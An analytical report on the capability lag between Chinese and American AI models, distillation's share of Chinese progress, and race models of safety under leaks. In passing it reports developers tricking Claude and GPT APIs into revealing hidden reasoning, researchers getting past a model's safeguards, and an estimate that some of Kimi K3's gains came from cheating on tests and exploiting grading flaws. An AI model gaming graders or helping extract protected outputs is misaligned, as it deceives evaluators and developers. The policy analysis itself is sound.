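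K3's results are uneven. The Decoder reports that it ranked first for web-page code, ahead of Fable 5, in a ranking based on human preference. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, K3 got about 39% right, while some American models got close to 90%.

Some widely quoted figures are percentages that compare scores, and there is no fixed rate for converting them into months of lag. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The score gap between two models also depends on the test. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4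 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on a science exam that both had nearly mastered, and 34 points behind on PortBench.

By contrast, Ahmed (2026) gave the highest recent figure on 27 November, warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months and citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That figure is an upper limit and partly a prediction. A lag of that size also doesn't require Chinese developers to slow down. If no Chinese model had passed K3 by 27 November, the lag counted from GPT-5.4 Pro would have grown to 8.8 months just because time had passed.

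### How the measurements mislead

Developers can raise their scores on the benchmarks buyers look at by collecting training material that resembles the questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others, so its index may understate how far behind Chinese models are, most of which are open-weight. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that its performance is about what one would expect for its size.

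Fresh tasks help check for this, because nobody can have trained on them. For example, DeepSeek-R1's slight lead over o1 on AIME disappeared on the next year's problems. V4's poor results on CAISI's private tests fit the same pattern, but they don't prove that DeepSeek trained on test questions. A model can also do worse on new tasks because its training covered too narrow a range of problems, or because the new tasks are longer and require different skills.

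Comparing release dates can understate the American lead. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the general public, and its own staff had been using a version since 24 February. The model has no official index score, but scaling01 estimates it at 161, well above K3. Counting from February would increase K3's lag only from 4.4 to 4.7 months, because OpenAI released a model better than K3 soon afterwards. The effect was larger for R1, which came four months after OpenAI announced o1 but only one month after it released the full model. Chinese developers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so a fair correction would have to adjust both dates.

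Unreleased models matter more for the forward-looking lag. A projection by scaling01 has the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview arriving in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag. The projection used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch AI later scored K3 almost two points higher, which would make the projected date somewhat earlier.

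Index scores also don't include running costs, which are often lower for Chinese models. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a user who wants a cheap model that is good enough, the Chinese one may not be behind at all. K3 is less of a bargain because it is slow and uses a lot of tokens.

Finally, China could stay the same number of months behind while the difference in what the models can do grows, because progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower pace and 8.2 at the faster one. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon,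 the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model seven months ahead could once handle tasks 1.6 times as long as its follower could, and can now handle tasks about three times as long.

### The lag since DeepSeek-R1

The table shows the calculation from the K3 example for R1 and every later Chinese model, up to K3, that raised the country's record by at least one point. The last column gives the gap between each model and the best American model released by the same date.

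| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag in months | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, new version | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
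| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |

These lags are mostly shorter than Epoch AI's seven-month average because they are measured when each Chinese model is closest to the US frontier. R1's figure of 1.1 months understates its lag, since it counts from the full release of o1. After R1, the lag varied between about three and eight months with no clear trend. The last three lags are shorter than most earlier ones, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in K3's score alone.

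The gap in points roughly tripled between R1 and the spring of 2026, and K3 then closed much of it. Qwen3.7-Max was about five months behind, which was ordinary, but it trailed by more than eight points because American models had improved so much in those months.

Other evidence also suggests a modest narrowing. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in cyber capabilities, while the recent ones lagged by four to seven. It warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by METR's time horizon and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open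 models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August, scored within a point of K3, so K3 was not a lone success. The scores up to then suggest that a new Chinese flagship lags American models by about four to five months on mostly public tests, and by longer on private tests and the hardest maths. They give no sign that Chinese models are about to overtake American ones, or that the lag in months is steadily growing. The scores also come from a period when American companies were developing at full speed, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider the lag a poor guide to a slowdown.

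## How much of China's progress depends on US work

Separating homegrown from US-derived progress would require knowing how fast Chinese models would improve if American advances stopped reaching Chinese developers. Nobody has observed this, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence. People also differ on which advances they imagine stopping. Most of the public dispute is about distillation alone, but a developer that could no longer query Claude or GPT would still have American papers, downloadable models and the news that some new method works.

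### Why capability curves can't settle it

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady gap, but this doesn't show how much they depend on US work. A developer that started late and worked independently at the same speed would stay a steady distance behind. So would a developer that copied everything, because falling further behind would give it more to copy.

Suppose American models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly their recent speed, and Chinese models stay exactly five months behind. Chinese models then also gain 14 points a year, but the scores are consistent with any split between homegrown and US-derived progress. The last column shows what the lag would be a year after all leaks stopped, if homegrown progress continued at the same speed.

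| Homegrown points a year | US-derived points a year | Lag before the cut-off | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 7 | 7 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 0 | 14 | 5 months | 17 months |

The three cases look identical until the leaks stop. After that, the lag grows by a month every month if all of China's progress came from US work, by half a month if half of it did, and not at all if none did. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone is equivalent to about four months of lag, so a complete cut-off would have to last about eight months before a half-dependent China looked clearly different from an independent one.

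### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined this question by looking at developers' spending. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with so much less money could keep up. It could find better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could put it in the lead. The other two mainly help it catch up, although a company that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

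Epoch AI then asks whether each approach helps the company with less compute more than its competitor. If a new technique makes both companies three times as efficient, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold.

Epoch AI thinks richer companies probably invent faster than poorer ones. Researchers need compute to test whether an algorithm works in large models, and some innovations, including the Transformer, save more compute the larger the training run. Richer companies also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Poorer companies may have an advantage too, because a shortage of chips pushes researchers towards risky ideas that might save a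 lot of compute, while a company with much larger training runs loses more when such an idea fails. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO are examples of what a shortage can produce.

Replication helps both sides, because American companies read Chinese papers and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate of how much companies gain from each other's research. When other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3%. Market value doesn't measure AI capability, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that replication could make up for a tenfold compute gap.

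Distillation does better on this test because it lets a poor company use a model it couldn't have afforded to train. Epoch AI used three cases to estimate how much compute distillation saves.

- DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Qwen models. The students needed several times less pretraining compute for their GPQA scores than models without a teacher, and for their MATH scores they needed hundreds of times less or better still. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests.
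- Olmo 3, the open American model. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

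These cases measure different things, and neither token counts nor parameter counts convert directly into compute. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A developer that cares about only a few skills can save much more compute.

Even a several-fold saving may overstate how much Chinese developers need American models. American companies distil too. Interconnects notes that they keep some models for internal use to generate training data for the models they sell, so part of the saving is available to both sides and doesn't narrow the gap. The R1 experiment also compares having a teacher model with having none, whereas a Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could still learn from R1, GLM or Kimi K3. Florian Brand, who discusses open models with Nathan Lambert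 in Interconnects, says it is an open question how much better a student model would be if it learned from the latest Claude's data rather than data from an open model two generations older. He doesn't expect a paper to answer this, because whoever published it would have to reveal how they tricked Claude into showing its reasoning.

### What a compute saving is worth in months

A reduction in compute can be converted into months of lag. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year.

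Suppose a Chinese and an American company use equally good methods, but the Chinese company has a tenth of the compute, and neither company's compute changes. The Chinese model then matches the American model from the time when American methods were ten times less efficient. That was t years ago, where 6ᵗ = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If distillation saves the Chinese company a factor of three, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold. The lag falls to ln 3.3 / ln 6 years, or about eight months, so distillation shortens it by seven months.

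American companies have also been adding compute, which shortens both lags. An older American model had fewer chips behind it as well as worse methods, so one doesn't have to go back as far to find a model that the Chinese company can match. If both companies' compute grows c-fold a year, the formula becomes

lag in months = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(6c)

| Yearly growth in compute | Lag without distillation | Lag with a threefold saving | Months saved |
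|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Twofold | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Fourfold | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The figures from Ho and colleagues imply that frontier training compute grew slightly more than fourfold a year, so the last row is the most realistic for that period. Kaplan and McCandlish's comments about recent Claude models suggest that growth has been slower since.

The lag in the last row almost exactly matches Kimi K3's, but this is probably a coincidence. The tenfold gap is based on the total compute spending of two fairly small Chinese companies, and Alibaba and ByteDance can afford far more. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* adds that Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. The assumption that methods improve sixfold a year is no more certain. If they improve only threefold, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimated, the lags in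 the first row become 25 and 13 months, and distillation shortens the lag by a full year.

The formula also assumes that the compute gap stays the same. If American compute grew fourfold a year and Chinese compute only twofold, the gap would double each year and add 2.6 months to the lag. After two years, this would set Chinese developers back more than losing distillation would. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has hardly changed so far, which would explain the steady lag even without copying. It sees reasons for the gap to widen in the next few years, including the export controls and the American data centre boom. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

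### A one-off loss or slower growth

The calculation assumes that distillation reduces the compute developers need by a fixed proportion. If that is right, losing it would set Chinese developers back once, by some months, and they would then improve as fast as before. Investor Kevin Xu similarly expects, in his newsletter Interconnected, that a permanent cut-off would be a temporary setback for the companies that have come to rely on distillation. He thinks it would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. Xu also expects Chinese suppliers to meet any new demand for training data. Lambert has heard that such an industry is emerging, although its budgets are far below the billions of dollars that he says Anthropic spends on data.

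*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* explains how a developer could train a model to reason without a teacher model's reasoning traces. The developer can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune the model on the correct solutions and repeat the process. This wastes some compute but gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Microsoft says it recently used a similar approach to train a model to reason from scratch. The post expresses moderate scepticism that Microsoft removed every outside reasoning trace from the training data, because such traces are now all over the internet.

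CNAS is more worried about lasting effects, arguing that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If better models speed up research, a developer that can no longer distil American models will fall further behind each year. In April Epoch AI described the effect of AI on AI research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. The one-off estimate may therefore be about right for 2026 but too low for 2028.

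According to Interconnects, Xu has also suggested that losing access to American models could instead make Chinese companies stronger in the long run, because companies that depend on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. R1-Zero shows that at least one company had learned some of those techniques by January 2025, while it still had that access.

A cut-off that stopped methods from leaking as well would slow growth more clearly, because researchers find new methods all the time, though Chinese developers would lose only the ones they wouldn't have found themselves. Moonshot says its changes to the model's design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which it had released a year earlier. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that is about six months of frontier progress. But Lambert traces one of the new components, Kimi Delta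 Attention, to a family of designs that academics did much to develop, including Gated Delta Networks from 2024 and the earlier Mamba. Moonshot needed considerable skill to turn published ideas into a very large working model, but the ideas came partly from abroad.

### The dispute over distillation's share

The strongest claims about distillation come from Washington. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it essential to the rise of Chinese AI models. He thinks step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable capability to distill, because it is the most expensive to build and the one where American developers have the clearest lead. Others who have studied the question consider distillation useful but secondary.

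| Who | Judgement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A US official, in Reuters | Distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap | None reported |
| Anthropic | Distillation and evasion of the chip controls have let China stay close | Campaigns it says it detected |
| Cheung | Distillation is essential to the rise of Chinese models | Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 |
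| Toner | It gives a boost but is unlikely to be the main factor | The reported campaigns, set against other legal and illegal channels |
| Two people familiar with Chinese developers, in Reuters | It is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design | Knowledge of how the developers work |
| Fedasiuk | Stopping "distillation attacks" would slow Chinese progress but not stop it | R1's reinforcement learning and Moonshot's work on teams of agents |
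| Lambert, in Interconnects | It can gain a developer a few months in a specific field | Experience of training models, and research on which teachers work |

The US official's claim has a problem besides the missing evidence. Measured in months, the gap has narrowed only modestly since mid-2025, if at all. So the question is why the gap hasn't grown, and stable ratios of compute could explain that too.

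Anthropic's claim covers chips as well as distillation. In its paper on 2028, the company wrote that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting on both. The lag is about five months, so it would have to grow by seven to 19 months in roughly two years. For that to happen, by the arithmetic of the first table, Chinese developers would have to lose between 30% and 80% of their speed. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the longer lead would come from chips and how much from distillation.

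Fedasiuk's view carries some weight because he supports sanctions against Chinese companies that collect model outputs by fraud, and his case would be stronger if distillation played a larger role. Dean Ball's view also carries some weight. He is a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, yet thezvi quotes him as saying that distillation can't explain away K3's performance.

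Lambert argues that distillation isn't enough to build a leading model. If it were, anyone could catch up with GLM or Kimi K3, whose weights and reasoning traces are open, and nobody has. Thinking Machines began fine-tuning Inkling with Kimi data, but Lambert doesn't consider it to be in the same class as K3. That isn't conclusive, because the data came from the older K2.5, but it does show that a good teacher model is not sufficient. We can't tell from this argument how much worse K3 would be without American teacher models.

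K3's first place in Arena's ranking for web-page code, ahead of Claude Fable 5, is also evidence against pure copying, because a model that only imitated Claude would be unlikely to beat it. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Moonshot could still have started from Claude's answers and improved on them through reinforcement learning.

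The most detailed attempt to quantify the causes is a guess that independent researcher Gavin Leech posted shortly after K3's release. thezvi reproduces it in full.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting flaws in the grading | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
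| Innovations that American models didn't already include | 10% |
| Real gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

*America First* cites Leech's numbers as a sign that slower US progress would probably slow Chinese developers too, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. However, according to thezvi, Leech was dividing up only K3's "outsized benchmark gains", so the 15% is a share of those gains. It leaves out the pretraining behind most of the model's knowledge and whatever earlier Kimi models had already learned from Claude, so it can't be converted into a share of Chinese progress.

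Leech also assigns only three of the 15 percentage points to imitation of Claude's answers, and the other 12 to American models grading Moonshot's training data or picking the best of several answers. Lambert objects to the cost of such grading, but he is discussing large reinforcement learning runs, such as Thinking Machines' final one, which he recalls involved about 20 to 40 million attempts. Leech may be thinking of smaller sets of examples.

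Comparing K3's training stages is a better way to estimate the effect in months. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the quality of K3's pretraining about eight months behind the frontier, but the finished model was only about four and a half months behind on Epoch AI's index. Better post-training therefore seems to have saved Moonshot three or four months, and distillation contributes mostly to post-training. Some of that saving must come from Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. But without American help, its post-training might have been even further behind than its pretraining, so distillation could have saved more than three or four months. The three-to-four-month estimate is close to the four months in the last row of the compute calculation and to Lambert's "few months", though he meant single fields such as physics.

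### What happened when access tightened

Past restrictions on American models offer a rough test of these estimates. If Chinese developers depend heavily on those models and the restrictions worked, the lag should have grown afterwards.

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces from the start, and Google later hid Gemini's. The lag did grow for a time, from between three and five months in mid-2025 to almost eight in March 2026. But by then Chinese developers could train on the traces of R1, which DeepSeek had released openly in January 2025. According to Lambert, they also continued to get American traces by tricking the Claude and GPT APIs into revealing them. Over the same period, American companies expanded their use of reinforcement learning, which requires a lot of compute, and that alone could have increased the lag.

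Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers in September 2025 is a clearer date for comparison. The three record-setting Chinese models before the ban, from R1 to Qwen3 Thinking, lagged by an average of 3.2 months at release. The six after it, up to K3, lagged by an average of 5.7 months. Much of the difference comes from R1, whose lag of 1.1 months is misleadingly short, and without it the earlier average is 4.3 months. The lag then fell from 7.8 months in March 2026 to 4.4 in July, while the ban was still in force.

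The ban also failed to keep Chinese developers away from Claude. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in the spring of 2026. Earlier, when American developers tightened access after DeepSeek's distillation, Chinese companies continued to get in through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation reported by ASIS International. So the scores after September 2025 show what happens when one company bans Chinese customers, but they provide very little evidence of how Chinese developers would do without Claude.

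Hacking may be a better test, because American models refuse many requests for help with it, so there should be less to distil. K3 seems relatively weak there. One security researcher quoted by thezvi found it worse than Grok 4.5, a model from Musk's company, on most of his tests. McGuire estimates that China lags by about six months in cyber capabilities, which is also longer than K3's overall lag on Epoch AI's index. But the commenter who suggested refusals as the cause thought it more likely that open-weight models reason less well. Another commenter pointed out that a developer can leave hacking out of its training data. The tests also differ too much to attribute the difference of a month or two between the two lags to distillation.

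In 2026 some of the strongest American models, including Mythos Preview, were not generally available. The US government temporarily restricted both Fable and Mythos. According to Gordon, it did so after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. Officials also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first. Moonshot still released K3 in July and cut China's lag behind the US by almost three months. scaling01 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had come out just seven days earlier, so Moonshot could hardly have trained K3 on it, and Fable 5 was probably too recent as well.

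K3 therefore shows that a Chinese developer can make good progress without the newest American models, but not that it could manage without any. K3 performs about as well as American models from February and March 2026, and Moonshot had months to collect answers from those and earlier ones. Training on another model's answers also takes time, so any effect of withholding Mythos would appear in Chinese models trained from the second half of 2026 onwards.

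## What a lead is worth when advances leak

Chinese models usually match a given American model's capabilities within four to eight months, through some mix of copying and independent work. In that time, the American company can earn money, its government can gain a military or political advantage, and both can use some of the time to work on safety. How much these gains are worth depends largely on what the leader keeps after its rival catches up.

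### What a few months can buy

A company can charge a high price for a capability only while nobody else offers it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the cost of running a model fell 280-fold in under two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Cheap Chinese models that match American ones from a few months earlier add to the pressure on prices. Some profit outlasts the lead, because customers who have built a model into their software find it costly to switch.

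Military and political gains from a lead differ in how long they last. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that urges democracies to lock in a lead over China, uses the example of Mozilla, which, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs stay fixed even after a Chinese model gains the same ability. An attacker with the same head start could have used it to break into networks and stay there. But if an army's only advantage is that its drones pick targets better, it loses that advantage once the other army's drones catch up.

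Abiri therefore asks what a country would have to achieve during a short lead to justify giving up safety rules for it. It might secure its critical infrastructure, set the standards that everyone else adopts, or make a breakthrough in defence. If it does none of these before its rivals get the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, it has taken the risks for very little.

Time for safety is different, because using the lead for it shrinks the lead. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead for extra safety work. They doubt that the US government would choose to use its lead that way. A willing leader would still have to decide how much of its lead to give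 up.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this decision. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

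A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that at s(1 − e). It holds back as long as

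s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety level, s, to the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. Any more caution would tempt the second team to reduce its own safety and overtake.

Now suppose the leader has a gap of 0.6, and leaks then halve it to 0.3.

| Enmity e | Safety at a gap of 0.6 | Risk of disaster | Safety at a gap of 0.3 | Risk of disaster |
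|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 70% |

Halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the enmity. If leaks halve every gap, the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities rises from 42% to 67%, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5. A leader can lose half its gap and still take every precaution only if the original gap was at least twice the enmity.

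Safety also depends on how advances reach rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals should share technologies or discoveries to build trust. If sharing halved the enmity as well as the gap, the leader could stay as safe as before. Copying through disguised accounts narrows the gap without building trust, and Washington's reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that such copying increases enmity.

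The model shows the direction of these effects but not their size, since nobody knows how to convert five months of lag into a value of Δ. It also assumes the race ends when one team wins, but a company that comes second still finishes its AI system and releases it.

### What later models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is more dangerous when each team knows the other's capability. With the same values as before, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, both choose complete safety. When they know each other's, the average risk is 42%. This suggests that American companies should keep quiet about how good their models are.

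Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because the two firms in their model can respond to each other over time. Each continually chooses a speed, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable if the risk is low, only restraint if it is high, and either can be stable in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

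Other models differ on whether a shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out of each side's decision and both race however large the risk is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that pausing is in a state's own interest at some levels of cost. Much seems to depend on whether one side's restraint makes the disaster less likely or the other side would cause it anyway.

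A large lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This finding complicates the first model, in which a wider gap is always safer because only the winner's precautions matter.

None of these models includes leaks directly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds them by splitting the follower's progress into its own research, at speed a, and spillovers that close a fraction δ of the gap G each month:

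follower's speed = a + δG

The spillovers shrink as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy. If the leader stops completely and a stays constant, the follower needs

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months to catch up. The following table applies this formula to a follower that was six months behind and keeping pace before the leader stopped.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from leaks | Months to catch up with a stationary leader |
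|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Half | 8 |
| Four fifths | 12 |

Leaks keep the gap small while the leader is advancing, which leaves less room for safety. But if the leader slows down, a follower that depends on leaks is less of a threat than an independent one at the same distance.

In Gan's main scenario, leaks provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated that share from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data on China. If distillation and published methods contribute half of China's progress, the same six-month lead gives the United States about eight months before China catches up.

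### Leaks between companies and between states

Economists studied leaks long before language models existed. A standard model comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, who published *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* in 1988. Two firms sell the same product. Each first pays for research that lowers its production cost, and a fraction β of that saving leaks to the other firm. They then compete for customers. If each firm chooses its research alone, it aims for a saving of

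x = (2 − β)m / (k − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If they choose their research together but still compete for customers, each aims for

x = (1 + β)m / (k − (1 + β)²)

Here m is the highest price any customer would pay minus the original cost, and k is larger when research is more expensive. With m = 10 and k = 9, the results are as follows.

| Share that leaks | Saving each firm aims for alone | Saving each firm aims for together |
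|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| All | 1.4 | 4.0 |

A firm acting alone does less research as leaks grow, because its research also lowers its competitor's costs. Firms that decide together count the benefit to both, so they do more research than firms acting alone once more than half of the cost saving leaks.

The model implies that distillation reduces an AI company's reward for an expensive training run, though American spending has still risen steeply. The effect may matter more for safety research, which brings in less revenue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because they pay the costs upfront while others can easily use the results. Such research also suits cooperation, since the leader loses little when a rival's model becomes safer.

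The comparison with states is weaker. Two companies can both be satisfied with higher profits, but a government may reject an exchange that benefits its own country if it benefits the rival more. Companies can also sign a research contract and sue if the other side breaks it, which the United States and China can't do over AI. In the 1988 model, customers benefit from leaks because costs fall. But if the ability to find software flaws or design a weapon leaks, people outside both countries could be worse off.

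### Can the United States make its lead last?

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its first scenario, they close the gaps in chip controls, disrupt distillation and adopt AI faster in their economies, which lets democracies set the rules for the technology. In the second, they do nothing, and Chinese companies catch up or even take the lead, partly by using American chips. Authoritarian governments shape the rules and automate repression.

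In this account, the lead would last because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help build their successors. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. This is the same mechanism as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

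Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes most of these assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. He also rejects the idea that only two futures are possible, arguing that American companies already build on Chinese models and that a China that keeps pace in AI would not necessarily spread repression around the world.

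Ding mainly objects to Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and finds that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. If AI spreads the same way, a one-year lead and the leaks that shorten it matter less than how well each country uses its models.

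Ding's history may be a poor guide to software that helps write and install other software, and the Firefox repairs took weeks. But he is probably right about uses that require an army or a hospital to reorganise. Both views could be right for different uses, in which case a short lead would be worth much more in cyber operations than in logistics.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams when each knows only its own capability, not about the size of the gap between them. In the part of the model that does cover the gap, a larger one is safer. Ding's stronger argument is that tighter chip controls could make Beijing less willing to cooperate on checking how chips are used. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States is well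 ahead.

Abiri doubts that any lead can last. On Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But the advantage did not go on to disappear, and the lag measured in months has stayed roughly the same since mid-2025. A two-year lead or no lead at all would therefore break with recent experience.

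### The advantage that is harder to copy

Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, that the US should not rely on its lead in models, because China could take much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secret algorithms. The more durable American advantage is compute, which Parrack puts at nine to one. Other estimates of the ratio are ten (ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*), seven (Freedom Frequency's *America and China*) and about six, based on American and Chinese shares of 77% and 12% (RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, 2025).

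American compute is spread over more companies, so a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally good models. This is close to the square root of 3.5. Gan also uses a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed.

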